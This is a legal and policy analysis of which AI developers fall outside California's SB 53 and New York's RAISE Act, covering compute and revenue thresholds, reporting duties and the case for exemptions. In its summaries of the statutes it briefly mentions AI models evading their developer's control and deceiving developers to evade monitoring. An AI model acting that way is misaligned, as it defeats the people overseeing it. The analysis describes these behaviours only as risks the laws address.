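# AI developers outside frontier safety laws: exemption, reports to the legislature, and the options for closing the gap

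## Which AI developers frontier safety laws cover

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a cyberattack that no human directs. The first American state law of this kind is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The New York State Legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in 2026 amended it so that its definitions match California's almost word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a third law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

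The California and New York laws use two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A developer is covered once it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it has heavier duties if its revenue the year before also exceeded $500 million. Developers below the computing threshold have no duties under these laws, whatever their models can do. California legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

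### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Both laws start from the foundation model, which is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists software development, cybersecurity, scientific research and public services as uses people can adapt one such model for. This versatility makes foundation models hard to regulate by use alone, since the same model that helps a programmer find a flaw can help an attacker exploit it.

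To train a model is to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, through an enormous series of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the count of those operations. It is a total, like the mileage on a car. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the size of the model and the amount of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words):

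training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, a model with one trillion parameters passes 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach that total. If the chips rent for two dollars an hour each, the run costs close to $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, but at this scale no developer crosses the threshold by accident or without a lot of funding.

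Legislators care about what a model can do, but measuring that is slow and open to dispute, and nobody can do it before the model exists. Compute is easier to determine. A developer roughly knows its compute budget before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it advises the Legislature each year on the definitions, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on verification, because an outsider without the developer's records has to estimate it from guesses about model size, data and chip time.

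Both laws count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching number formats. They also count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on its initial run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold. Neither law counts the compute a model uses after training to work on a user's problem, although using more of it often improves the answers.

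A firm that downloads and adapts someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside SB 53. To count as a frontier developer under that law, a person must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, and the adapting firm has used only a small fraction of that amount.

Legislators could have set the compute threshold elsewhere. The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time.

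### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly all the duties in the two laws concern one kind of danger. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if the feared outcome is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer's work on a frontier model, whether in building, storing, using or releasing it, must make a material contribution to that harm. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

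- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The conditions on scale of harm and type of incident must both be met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a generally useful explainer, lists them as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than its text.

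Legislators also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, falls in the value of shares, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Another exclusion covers information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model." A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

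The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only frontier models made by frontier developers. Taken literally, this means a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk, even if it helps to kill many people. The legislators must therefore be using the phrase in its everyday sense in their finding about smaller companies. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter is slightly wider, covering any foundation model, but still only one from a frontier developer.

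### The duties of each tier

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The table lists the duties of each.

| Duty | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
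| Publish and follow a safety framework, reviewed yearly | Yes | No | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
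| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Yes | Yes | No |
| File ownership details and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | Yes | No | No |

The main requirement is a published framework in which a large developer describes how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures the model's parameters against theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The state sets no standard for these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes in its analysis of the final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

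The basic transparency report contains much less. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Almost none of this would help a reader judge whether the model is dangerous.

Incident reporting requirements are stronger, at least on paper. The list of critical safety incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its parameters, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident under Californian law and 72 hours under New York's. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

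The civil penalties in California's and New York's laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's run up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, though the state might be able to act under another statute. Whistleblowing employees in California can still sue a frontier developer of any size.

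These thresholds were negotiated. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 was meant to carry forward the recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's RAISE Act, in the version first sent to the governor, defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended Act uses California's revenue test instead.

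### Where the laws stand in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, neither state has changed these thresholds since, and no court or federal statute has displaced either law. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California laws, one on independent audits of AI systems and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions no change in who SB 53 covers.

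The pressure has come from the federal government. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement about pre-emption, the doctrine under which federal law overrides state law. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The article also describes lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, but these concerned a different kind of law in Colorado, which the state rewrote before any court ruled.

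A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could still change the rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed in November to make the federal requirements a floor, which would let more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. At the start of December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and was still divided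 over whether one should override state laws (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Two ways of falling outside

Legislators have tended to conflate two reasons for leaving a developer out. The developer may have little money, so that compliance would be a heavy burden, or its models may be behind the frontier, so that they presumably add less danger. One finding in SB 53 is that the law should avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", as if the two went together. A later finding, about future risk, is worded more carefully, with "or" between the smaller companies and the models behind the frontier.

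A company can be rich without having good models, or have excellent models before it has any sales. The statutory thresholds also don't quite match these reasons. Revenue is a poor measure of resources for a firm funded by investors. The compute threshold is fixed, so it doesn't track how far a developer is behind the leaders. A developer two years behind is still a frontier developer if it once trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and more such developers will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

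The developers in the following cases are hypothetical, because companies seldom publish their training compute and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

The first example is a rich leader with $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, so it must meet every requirement in the table, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. If it also releases a small model trained with 10^25 operations, California encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving that model.

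Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold almost nothing. Because investment does not count as revenue, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, however capable its model is. It does not need a safety framework or risk assessments. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which in both laws means making it available to a third party for use or modification. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house therefore does not have to publish one, and only large developers have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The laboratory must still report incidents and tell the truth, and California's whistleblower protections still apply.

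This result is the hardest to defend on either rationale, because the laboratory is neither short of money nor behind. New York's earlier test of $100 million spent on compute would probably have covered it, given what a run of this size costs. The affiliate rule would also cover it if a rich company controlled it, because the parent's revenue would count. A minority stake without control would not be enough. Otherwise, the heavier duties begin only in the calendar year after the laboratory's revenue passes $500 million.

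A developer whose models all stay below the compute threshold has no obligations under either law, however high its revenue, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed that threshold. A firm with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore be exempt, though it could easily afford to comply. The only justification for exempting it is the assumption that less compute means less danger.

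A small developer can release a strong open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall once copies are out. If the developer has a few million dollars in revenue and trained the model on 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, it falls outside the laws on both revenue and compute. Everyone who downloads and modifies the model most likely falls outside them too. The compute threshold doesn't account for how capable a model is relative to its training compute, or for whether its developer can withdraw it.

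The last case fails at an earlier step, the definition of a foundation model. A foundation model must meet every part of that definition, and a model trained only on protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design new ones, is hardly "designed for generality of output". Such a model is therefore not a frontier model even if it took 10^27 operations to train, and a company that builds nothing else is not a frontier developer however rich it is. The requirement of general output would remain an obstacle even if, as a lawyer might argue, a data set spanning the genomes of thousands of species is broad and the model adapts to many tasks within biology. The rich leader could also build such a model and leave it out of its safety framework, although help with biological weapons is among the dangers the law exists to prevent. A general language model with extra training on biology papers remains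 a foundation model, and the extra training adds to its count of operations.

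## The duty to report on developers left outside the law

The July 8, 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required the state's Attorney General to send the Legislature a report, with a proposal, if the Attorney General determined that smaller and lagging developers may create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could not have brought those developers under the law without a new statute. Before passing the bill, legislators replaced this requirement with a yearly report on a different subject. They kept a sentence about smaller companies in the bill's findings, which impose no duties.

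### How the clause arose

Governor Newsom gave one reason to worry about small developers when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones that bill covered, or more so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints his veto message in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The working group he then convened recommended in June 2025 that policymakers provide ways to change thresholds over time and to replace one metric with another. A month later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

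Wiener's July text set a single tier of duties for every "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Attorney General could replace this definition by regulation. The original wording would stay in force only until a regulation replaced it. SB 1047 would have given a similar power to a new state board. The committee explained that the Attorney General could have changed the kind of test as well as the number, for instance to consider what a model can do or how much money its developer has. The bill says the Attorney General "may" update the definition, although the committee described the update as "required".

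However, the regulations had to make the definition fit "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. Wiener told the committee much the same, and the bill's supporters assured it that smaller companies would bear no burden. This left open what the Attorney General should do on learning that the danger came from other developers. The drafters addressed that question two subdivisions later, in the reporting clause.

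The committee kept the clause on July 16 when it added a second condition to the definition of a large developer, annual revenue of more than $100 million. The clause became more important because a developer could now train a model above the compute threshold and still have no duties under the bill if its revenue was too low.

### What the Attorney General had to do

Under the single-sentence clause, the duty began only if "the Attorney General determines" that certain developers were dangerous. The drafters set no deadline for considering the question and did not require an investigation. They listed several matters the Attorney General had to weigh before adopting a regulation, but none for this determination. An Attorney General who never looked into small developers would have complied. Courts will generally order an official to perform a clear duty but not to reach a particular conclusion,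 so a resident who thought the danger obvious would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

The clause covered "less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier". The "or" separates a lack of money from a lack of capability, which is an improvement on the finding that combines them. However, the bill sets no clear boundary for either group. "Less well-resourced" presumably means poorer than the developers the regulations were aimed at, but the bill contains no figure apart from the revenue test. "Significantly behind" could mean a capability lag of six months or of three years, and a rich company whose models are slightly behind the best is neither at the frontier nor significantly behind it. The committee dropped "significantly" when it explained the clause, and described developers "not currently operating at the frontier", which would include nearly every developer.

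The Attorney General then had to judge whether these developers "may create substantial catastrophic risk". The word "may" requires little certainty, but "substantial" requires the risk to be large, and it is unclear how the two combine. Suppose experts think there is a one-in-five chance that a small company's open-weight model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. An Attorney General who stressed "may" would report this to the Legislature, but one who stressed "substantial" could reasonably wait for better evidence. The drafters also left it unclear whether the Attorney General should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

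A drafting fault made the standard even harder to apply. The July bill defined catastrophic risk as a risk from a large developer's work on a foundation model. Under that definition, a developer outside the law could not create catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could never have made the determination. The enacted law's findings contain the same fault, but it is harmless there because findings create no duties, whereas in the July clause the phrase triggered a legal duty. A court would probably have read the phrase in its everyday sense to avoid making the clause pointless, but a reluctant Attorney General could have cited the definition as a reason to do nothing.

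Once the Attorney General had made the determination, the report had to follow "promptly". The bill didn't define this as a number of days, though it gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Because the duty to report began only with the Attorney General's determination, the investigation before it could have taken two years without violating the requirement.

The only requirement for the report's content was that it come "with a proposal for managing this source of catastrophic risk". The Attorney General did not have to name developers, publish evidence, estimate costs or draft a bill. The proposal did not have to extend SB 53, and could have concerned the companies that rent out computing power or the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The Legislature had no duty to hold a hearing or a vote.

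The clause on smaller and lagging developers also had no rule about sensitive information. The committee's amendments created a separate yearly report on incidents, from which the Attorney General had to leave out anything that would compromise public safety or national security. Without such a rule for smaller and lagging developers, an Attorney General who learned that a freely downloadable model could help someone make a weapon would have had to decide how much of that to include in a report to 120 legislators.

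Finally, the Attorney General "shall not include those developers" in the definition of a large developer "without authorization in subsequently enacted legislation". Read strictly, "those developers" are the ones the Attorney General has just found to be dangerous. Other small developers were excluded only indirectly, because the regulations had to aim at well-resourced developers at the frontier. This reading gives dangerous developers the firmer protection, which the drafters can hardly have intended. They more likely wanted to assure small companies that no official could extend the law to them by regulation, even after a finding of danger.

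This assurance brings delay, and a small developer can release an open-weight model in an afternoon, after which no statute can recall the copies. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, nearly six months after Wiener's July 8 text. That was fast, because the Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill and Wiener was amending it in the Assembly. A new bill could take longer, especially if the report arrived just after the Legislature had finished its work for the year. Legislators can make an urgent statute effective at once, but only by a two-thirds vote in each house.

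### Which developers the July design would have reached

The July bill gave the Attorney General a power to regulate and a separate duty to report. Several of the hypothetical developers described earlier illustrate the boundary between the two.

A laboratory with $3 billion from investors, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and almost no sales would have been a large developer under the July 8 text, because that text had no revenue test. The committee's $100 million revenue test would have exempted it. But such a laboratory is well-resourced and at the frontier by any ordinary meaning of the words, so the Attorney General could have covered it again by regulation, for example by counting investment as well as revenue, without the Legislature's permission.

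The answer is less clear for a company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. If its models were nearly as good as the leading developers', the Attorney General could have argued for lowering or replacing the compute threshold to cover it, but if they were significantly worse, the report was the only option.

The clause was written for cases like the small company with an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. The company has little money and used far less compute than the threshold. Whatever the Attorney General learned about its model could lead to no more than a report and a proposal.

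Neither instrument would have worked well for a company that builds only protein or DNA models. The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" but not "foundation model", and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk depended on both terms. The Attorney General could still have raised the subject in a letter to legislators, but the bill did not require it.

The prohibition therefore stopped the Attorney General only from extending the law to developers that were poor or far behind. The Attorney General still had some power to correct the law if it had missed a rich or leading developer, but the September amendments removed that power too.

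### What legislators changed in September

The clause disappeared between the committee's July 16 hearing and September 5, 2025. The summary of the bill's September 2 version lists its main parts without mentioning the Department of Technology, while the summary of the September 5 version includes the department's duty to guide the Legislature on scope. The new report therefore probably entered the bill on September 5, and the old clause may well have been removed the same day. The September 5 date is an inference, because summaries leave things out.

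The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its September analysis and attributed them to the concerns of the bill's opponents. The list includes removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, which the Department of Technology's annual report was to replace. It does not separately mention the duty to report on smaller and lagging developers. The committee also gave no reason for dropping that duty, although several business groups were complaining at the time that the bill ignored small developers with capable models.

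The drafters may have deleted the whole subdivision because a ban on extending the law to small developers had no purpose once the Attorney General could no longer extend it to anyone. But only that ban, in the second half of the sentence, depended on the rulemaking power. Legislators could have kept the first half, which would have required someone to report a danger from developers outside the law. This duty would have imposed no direct cost on small companies.

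There was little time to raise this issue. The committee noted on September 11 that some advocates might not have updated their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, eight days after the date of the final amendments.

### The annual report that replaced the clause

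Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the duty as enacted. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and developments relevant to the law's purposes. It must then recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions and send the Legislature a report with its recommendations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the target for each:

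- "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development;
- "frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier";
- "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

This duty is stronger than the July clause in one respect, because the department has to look at the evidence every year, whether or not it suspects a problem. It is weaker in what the department has to look at. The July clause concerned danger from developers with less money or weaker models, although the Attorney General was free never to look into it. The department has to consider whether three definitions still match the leading developers, and it could do that conscientiously every year without ever mentioning an uncovered developer.

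The targets could even lead the department to recommend covering fewer developers. Suppose that in 2028 the leading companies train their models with 10^28 operations, and the department counts a model as being at the frontier if it used at least a tenth of that. The matching threshold would be 10^27. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, so it would not have to report incidents or publish transparency reports, and its employees would lose the law's whistleblower protections. Yet its model would have used five times the compute that brings a developer under the law today. With two more years of improvement in training methods, it would probably be more capable than the models legislators had in mind in 2025.

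The target for "frontier developer" could also lead the department to recommend a definition that releases a company whose only model above the threshold is years out of date, on the ground that the company itself is no longer "at the frontier."

If the leading companies found a way to train their best models with 5 × 10^25 operations, the current definition would miss those models, and the department would have to recommend a lower threshold or a different test. Some less capable developers might then come under the law as a side effect, but the change would be a response to what the leading companies were doing and would not consider the danger from other developers.

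The committee had a broader idea of the department's role. It explained that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient, and that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute or revenue. This suggests that at least some of those who worked on the bill expected the department to consider danger as well as rank. The section's opening words, "relevant to the purposes of this chapter", are broad enough to allow this. Because the report is only advice, little would stop the department from also covering smaller developers. But a cautious agency tends to report only on what it is asked to cover, and the wording of the three targets gives the department no particular reason to include those developers.

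The department's task covers the hypothetical laboratory that has $3 billion from investors but almost no revenue, because a definition meant for "well-resourced" developers fails if it misses such a company. For that laboratory, the department can recommend what the Attorney General could once have done by regulation. The task does not cover the hypothetical protein-model company. The department does not have to consider whether "foundation model" or "catastrophic risk" is defined too narrowly, because neither term is among the three definitions it must review.

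The change of author also matters. The department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have had both incident reports and whistleblowers' disclosures when writing the report on uncovered developers. Under the enacted law, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the Attorney General receives the disclosures. Each may share them with other agencies but does not have to. The July bill would also have let members of the public report incidents involving any foundation model, while the enacted definition of an incident covers only frontier models.

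California also requires public bodies to send the legislature two other reports. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must summarize critical safety incidents each year, and the Attorney General must summarize disclosures by covered employees. Both summaries are anonymized and aggregated. Because the incidents involve frontier models and the employees work for frontier developers, legislators are unlikely to learn much from either report about a company below the compute threshold.

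### The finding that stayed

Legislators kept the finding about smaller and lagging companies throughout. In the September text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the finding matches the committee's July print word for word, including the closing remark that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The California Legislature's enacted text has the same warning.

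The finding gives a reason for leaving some developers out for now and a condition for reconsidering. The July clause named the official who had to report it if that condition was met. Without the clause, nobody has the express job of deciding when "that time" has arrived. A court might use the finding to help interpret an unclear passage in the law, but could not use it to make an agency investigate small developers or to make the Legislature act.

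Still, a legislator who proposes to cover smaller developers can cite the finding to show that the Legislature foresaw the need when it passed SB 53, and that the exemption was never a judgment that these developers would stay safe. The finding also gives the Department of Technology a reasonable basis for going beyond its three definitions.

### New York and the other states

New York's reporting duty covers a wider subject and has a later deadline. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services must report each year from January 1, 2028, a year after the RAISE Act takes effect. Under the text the New York State Legislature adopted, the report must include anonymized information about incidents, anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, other relevant developments, and "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office sends it to the governor,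 the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two committees that deal with technology.

"This article" means the whole of the RAISE Act. The office can therefore recommend changes that California's department has no instruction to consider, such as a new definition of a foundation model or a light duty for open-weight developers below the compute threshold. Nothing requires it to focus its recommendations on frontier developers. But "if any" means the office can recommend nothing every year without explaining why, whereas California's department must at least state whether its definitions need changing.

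New York's legislators also left out California's reminder about smaller companies, which comes between the findings on incident reporting and collective safety. Their findings otherwise follow California's closely.

The New York office may adopt regulations to implement the Act, a power the Californian department lacks under section 22757.14. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These powers are unlikely to help with uncovered developers, because the Act itself sets the compute threshold and covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A rule that required reports from a developer with no frontier model would probably exceed the office's authority.

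Connecticut has joined California, New York and Illinois in enacting a frontier AI law, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey of state measures as of August. Connecticut's duties for frontier developers took effect on October 1, 2026, and those in Illinois SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. Both states use California's wording for a cyberattack or crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Recommendations made in California would not bind either state, so even if California adopted them, they would close the gap only there.

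Two bills pending in New York in August would strengthen the duties of developers the RAISE Act already covers. One would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, and the other would let a regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks. A legislature can keep adding to a frontier law in this way for years without reconsidering which developers it leaves out.

### The first Californian report and Congress

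The Department of Technology must complete its first assessment and recommendations by January 1, 2027, and must send its report to the Legislature "upon developing" them. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so the department will have one year of experience with the law to draw on. It cannot count on having the first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower disclosures, which are due only from January 2027.

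Either a narrow or a broad report would satisfy the statute, so whether the report helps with uncovered developers will depend on how the department reads its task. A narrow report would only compare the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million with the current leading developers. A broader one would also identify for legislators the capable models that fall below the compute threshold, and assess whether those models are getting closer to the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk.

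Congress could influence the recommendations without changing the department's duty to make them. Section 22757.14 requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that the definition is consistent with the Californian law's purposes. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, uses the same threshold as the Californian law, 10^26 operations. If Congress enacted it, the department would find it harder to recommend a lower threshold, because it would need to show that the lower number served the Californian law's purposes better than the federal one. It could do so with good evidence about smaller models.

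As introduced, the bill would also ban new state obligations for AI developers. The annual report would probably still be required, because the duty to write it falls on a state department and not on a developer. But legislators could do much less with the report, because the bill would forbid them from extending SB 53's duties to more developers. Representative Trahan's later proposal to treat federal requirements as a minimum would remove most of this difficulty. Neither version is law, so neither postpones the department's deadline.

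### The designs compared

The July bill has two rows in this table because the Attorney General's power to regulate and duty to report applied to different developers.

| Design | Trigger | Author | Deadline | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft: regulations | None; the Attorney General could choose to act | Attorney General | By January 1, 2027, then yearly, but optional | Could redefine "large developer" to fit well-resourced developers at the frontier |
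| California, July 2025 draft: report on smaller and lagging developers | A determination that they may create substantial catastrophic risk | Attorney General | "Promptly" after the determination | None over those developers without new legislation |
| California, as enacted | None; the duty recurs every year | Department of Technology | January 1, 2027, then yearly | None; can only recommend updates to three definitions |
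| New York, as amended in 2026 | None; the duty recurs every year, with recommendations "if any" | Office within the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2028, yearly | Can make rules under the Act, which applies only to frontier models |

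## The case for leaving smaller and lagging developers out

In California, supporters of exempting smaller and lagging developers argued that a first law should bind the few companies where new dangers are most likely to appear, spare everyone else the expense, and let legislators widen it later if necessary. Their argument does not assume that the exempt developers are harmless. A duty to report on those developers fits the argument, because legislators need some way of learning when to widen the law.

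Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended exemptions several times. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which Anthropic published the day before Senator Wiener's July text, proposed disclosure rules for the largest developers only. It gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending, and invited start-ups to comment on the figures. Nine days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 and cited Anthropic's figure.

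By September the revenue threshold was $500 million, and Anthropic supported that too. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the company wrote that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since overstated the exemption by describing SB 53 as exempting any company with revenue below $500 million. Frontier developers below that threshold still have the lighter duties.

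Amodei gave a different reason in 2026, during an argument about regulatory capture, the tendency of rules to end up serving the companies they regulate. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. This is a decent answer to the charge of capture, since a company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to propose exempting them from paperwork. But if exemptions do help smaller companies catch up, more of the exempt companies will have models that warrant concern.

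### Why start with the leading companies

One premise of the case for exemption is that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. The committee's July analysis quoted two warnings consistent with this. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies were at the frontier, but they also had teams looking for such dangers, and a small developer that never tests its models has no warnings to publish.

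The same analysis contains a counterexample. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The researchers didn't need a frontier model to do this, though turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. The premise holds best for dangers that depend on general ability, such as guiding a novice through a long procedure or running a cyberattack unaided.

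Even for those dangers, being first matters only for a while, because followers can later reproduce a leading model's alarming new capabilities. The premise therefore supports delaying the law's application to followers, and the proper length of that delay depends on how far their capabilities lag.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, offer a better reason to begin with the leading developers. They argue that the main task of frontier regulation for now is to learn what the risks are. Experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. If a law exists to gather evidence about the most advanced systems, a company two years behind has less to contribute. This is a sound reason to exempt it from disclosure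 duties, which make up most of SB 53, but not from a duty to prevent harm, because dangers that are well understood can still kill people.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the law to cover companies instead of individual models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly and depend on how the firm behaves from day to day. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one by one, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

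Supporters of regulating developers rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. A developer can let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of a model. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. For example, a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology could be combined with a weaker model that has that knowledge, and rules for single models would miss the combination.

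Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models also point to small models from leading companies. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, although it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law aimed at the company would cover both models. SB 53 only partly follows this approach, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover only its frontier models.

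Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may fail if dangerous capabilities spread, and that they would then "not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. A separate law could cover the companies that build such models if there were few of them, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules even then, which seems right. But their argument for regulating large companies first doesn't justify doing nothing about the others.

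### What compliance costs a small company

A developer needs staff to write a safety framework, test models against it and keep records. It needs many of these staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost falls hardest on small firms.

Suppose a large frontier developer needs five specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, and $500,000 for outside testers and lawyers to meet its full duties, a total of $2 million a year. Suppose also that a smaller frontier developer's lighter duties, mainly the basic transparency report and a procedure for reporting incidents, cost $20,000. These figures are assumptions meant to show how the burden varies with revenue, not estimates of what SB 53 costs any real company.

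| Assumed yearly cost | Share of $5 million revenue | Share of $100 million revenue | Share of $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties: $2 million | 40% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Lighter duties: $20,000 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.0004% |

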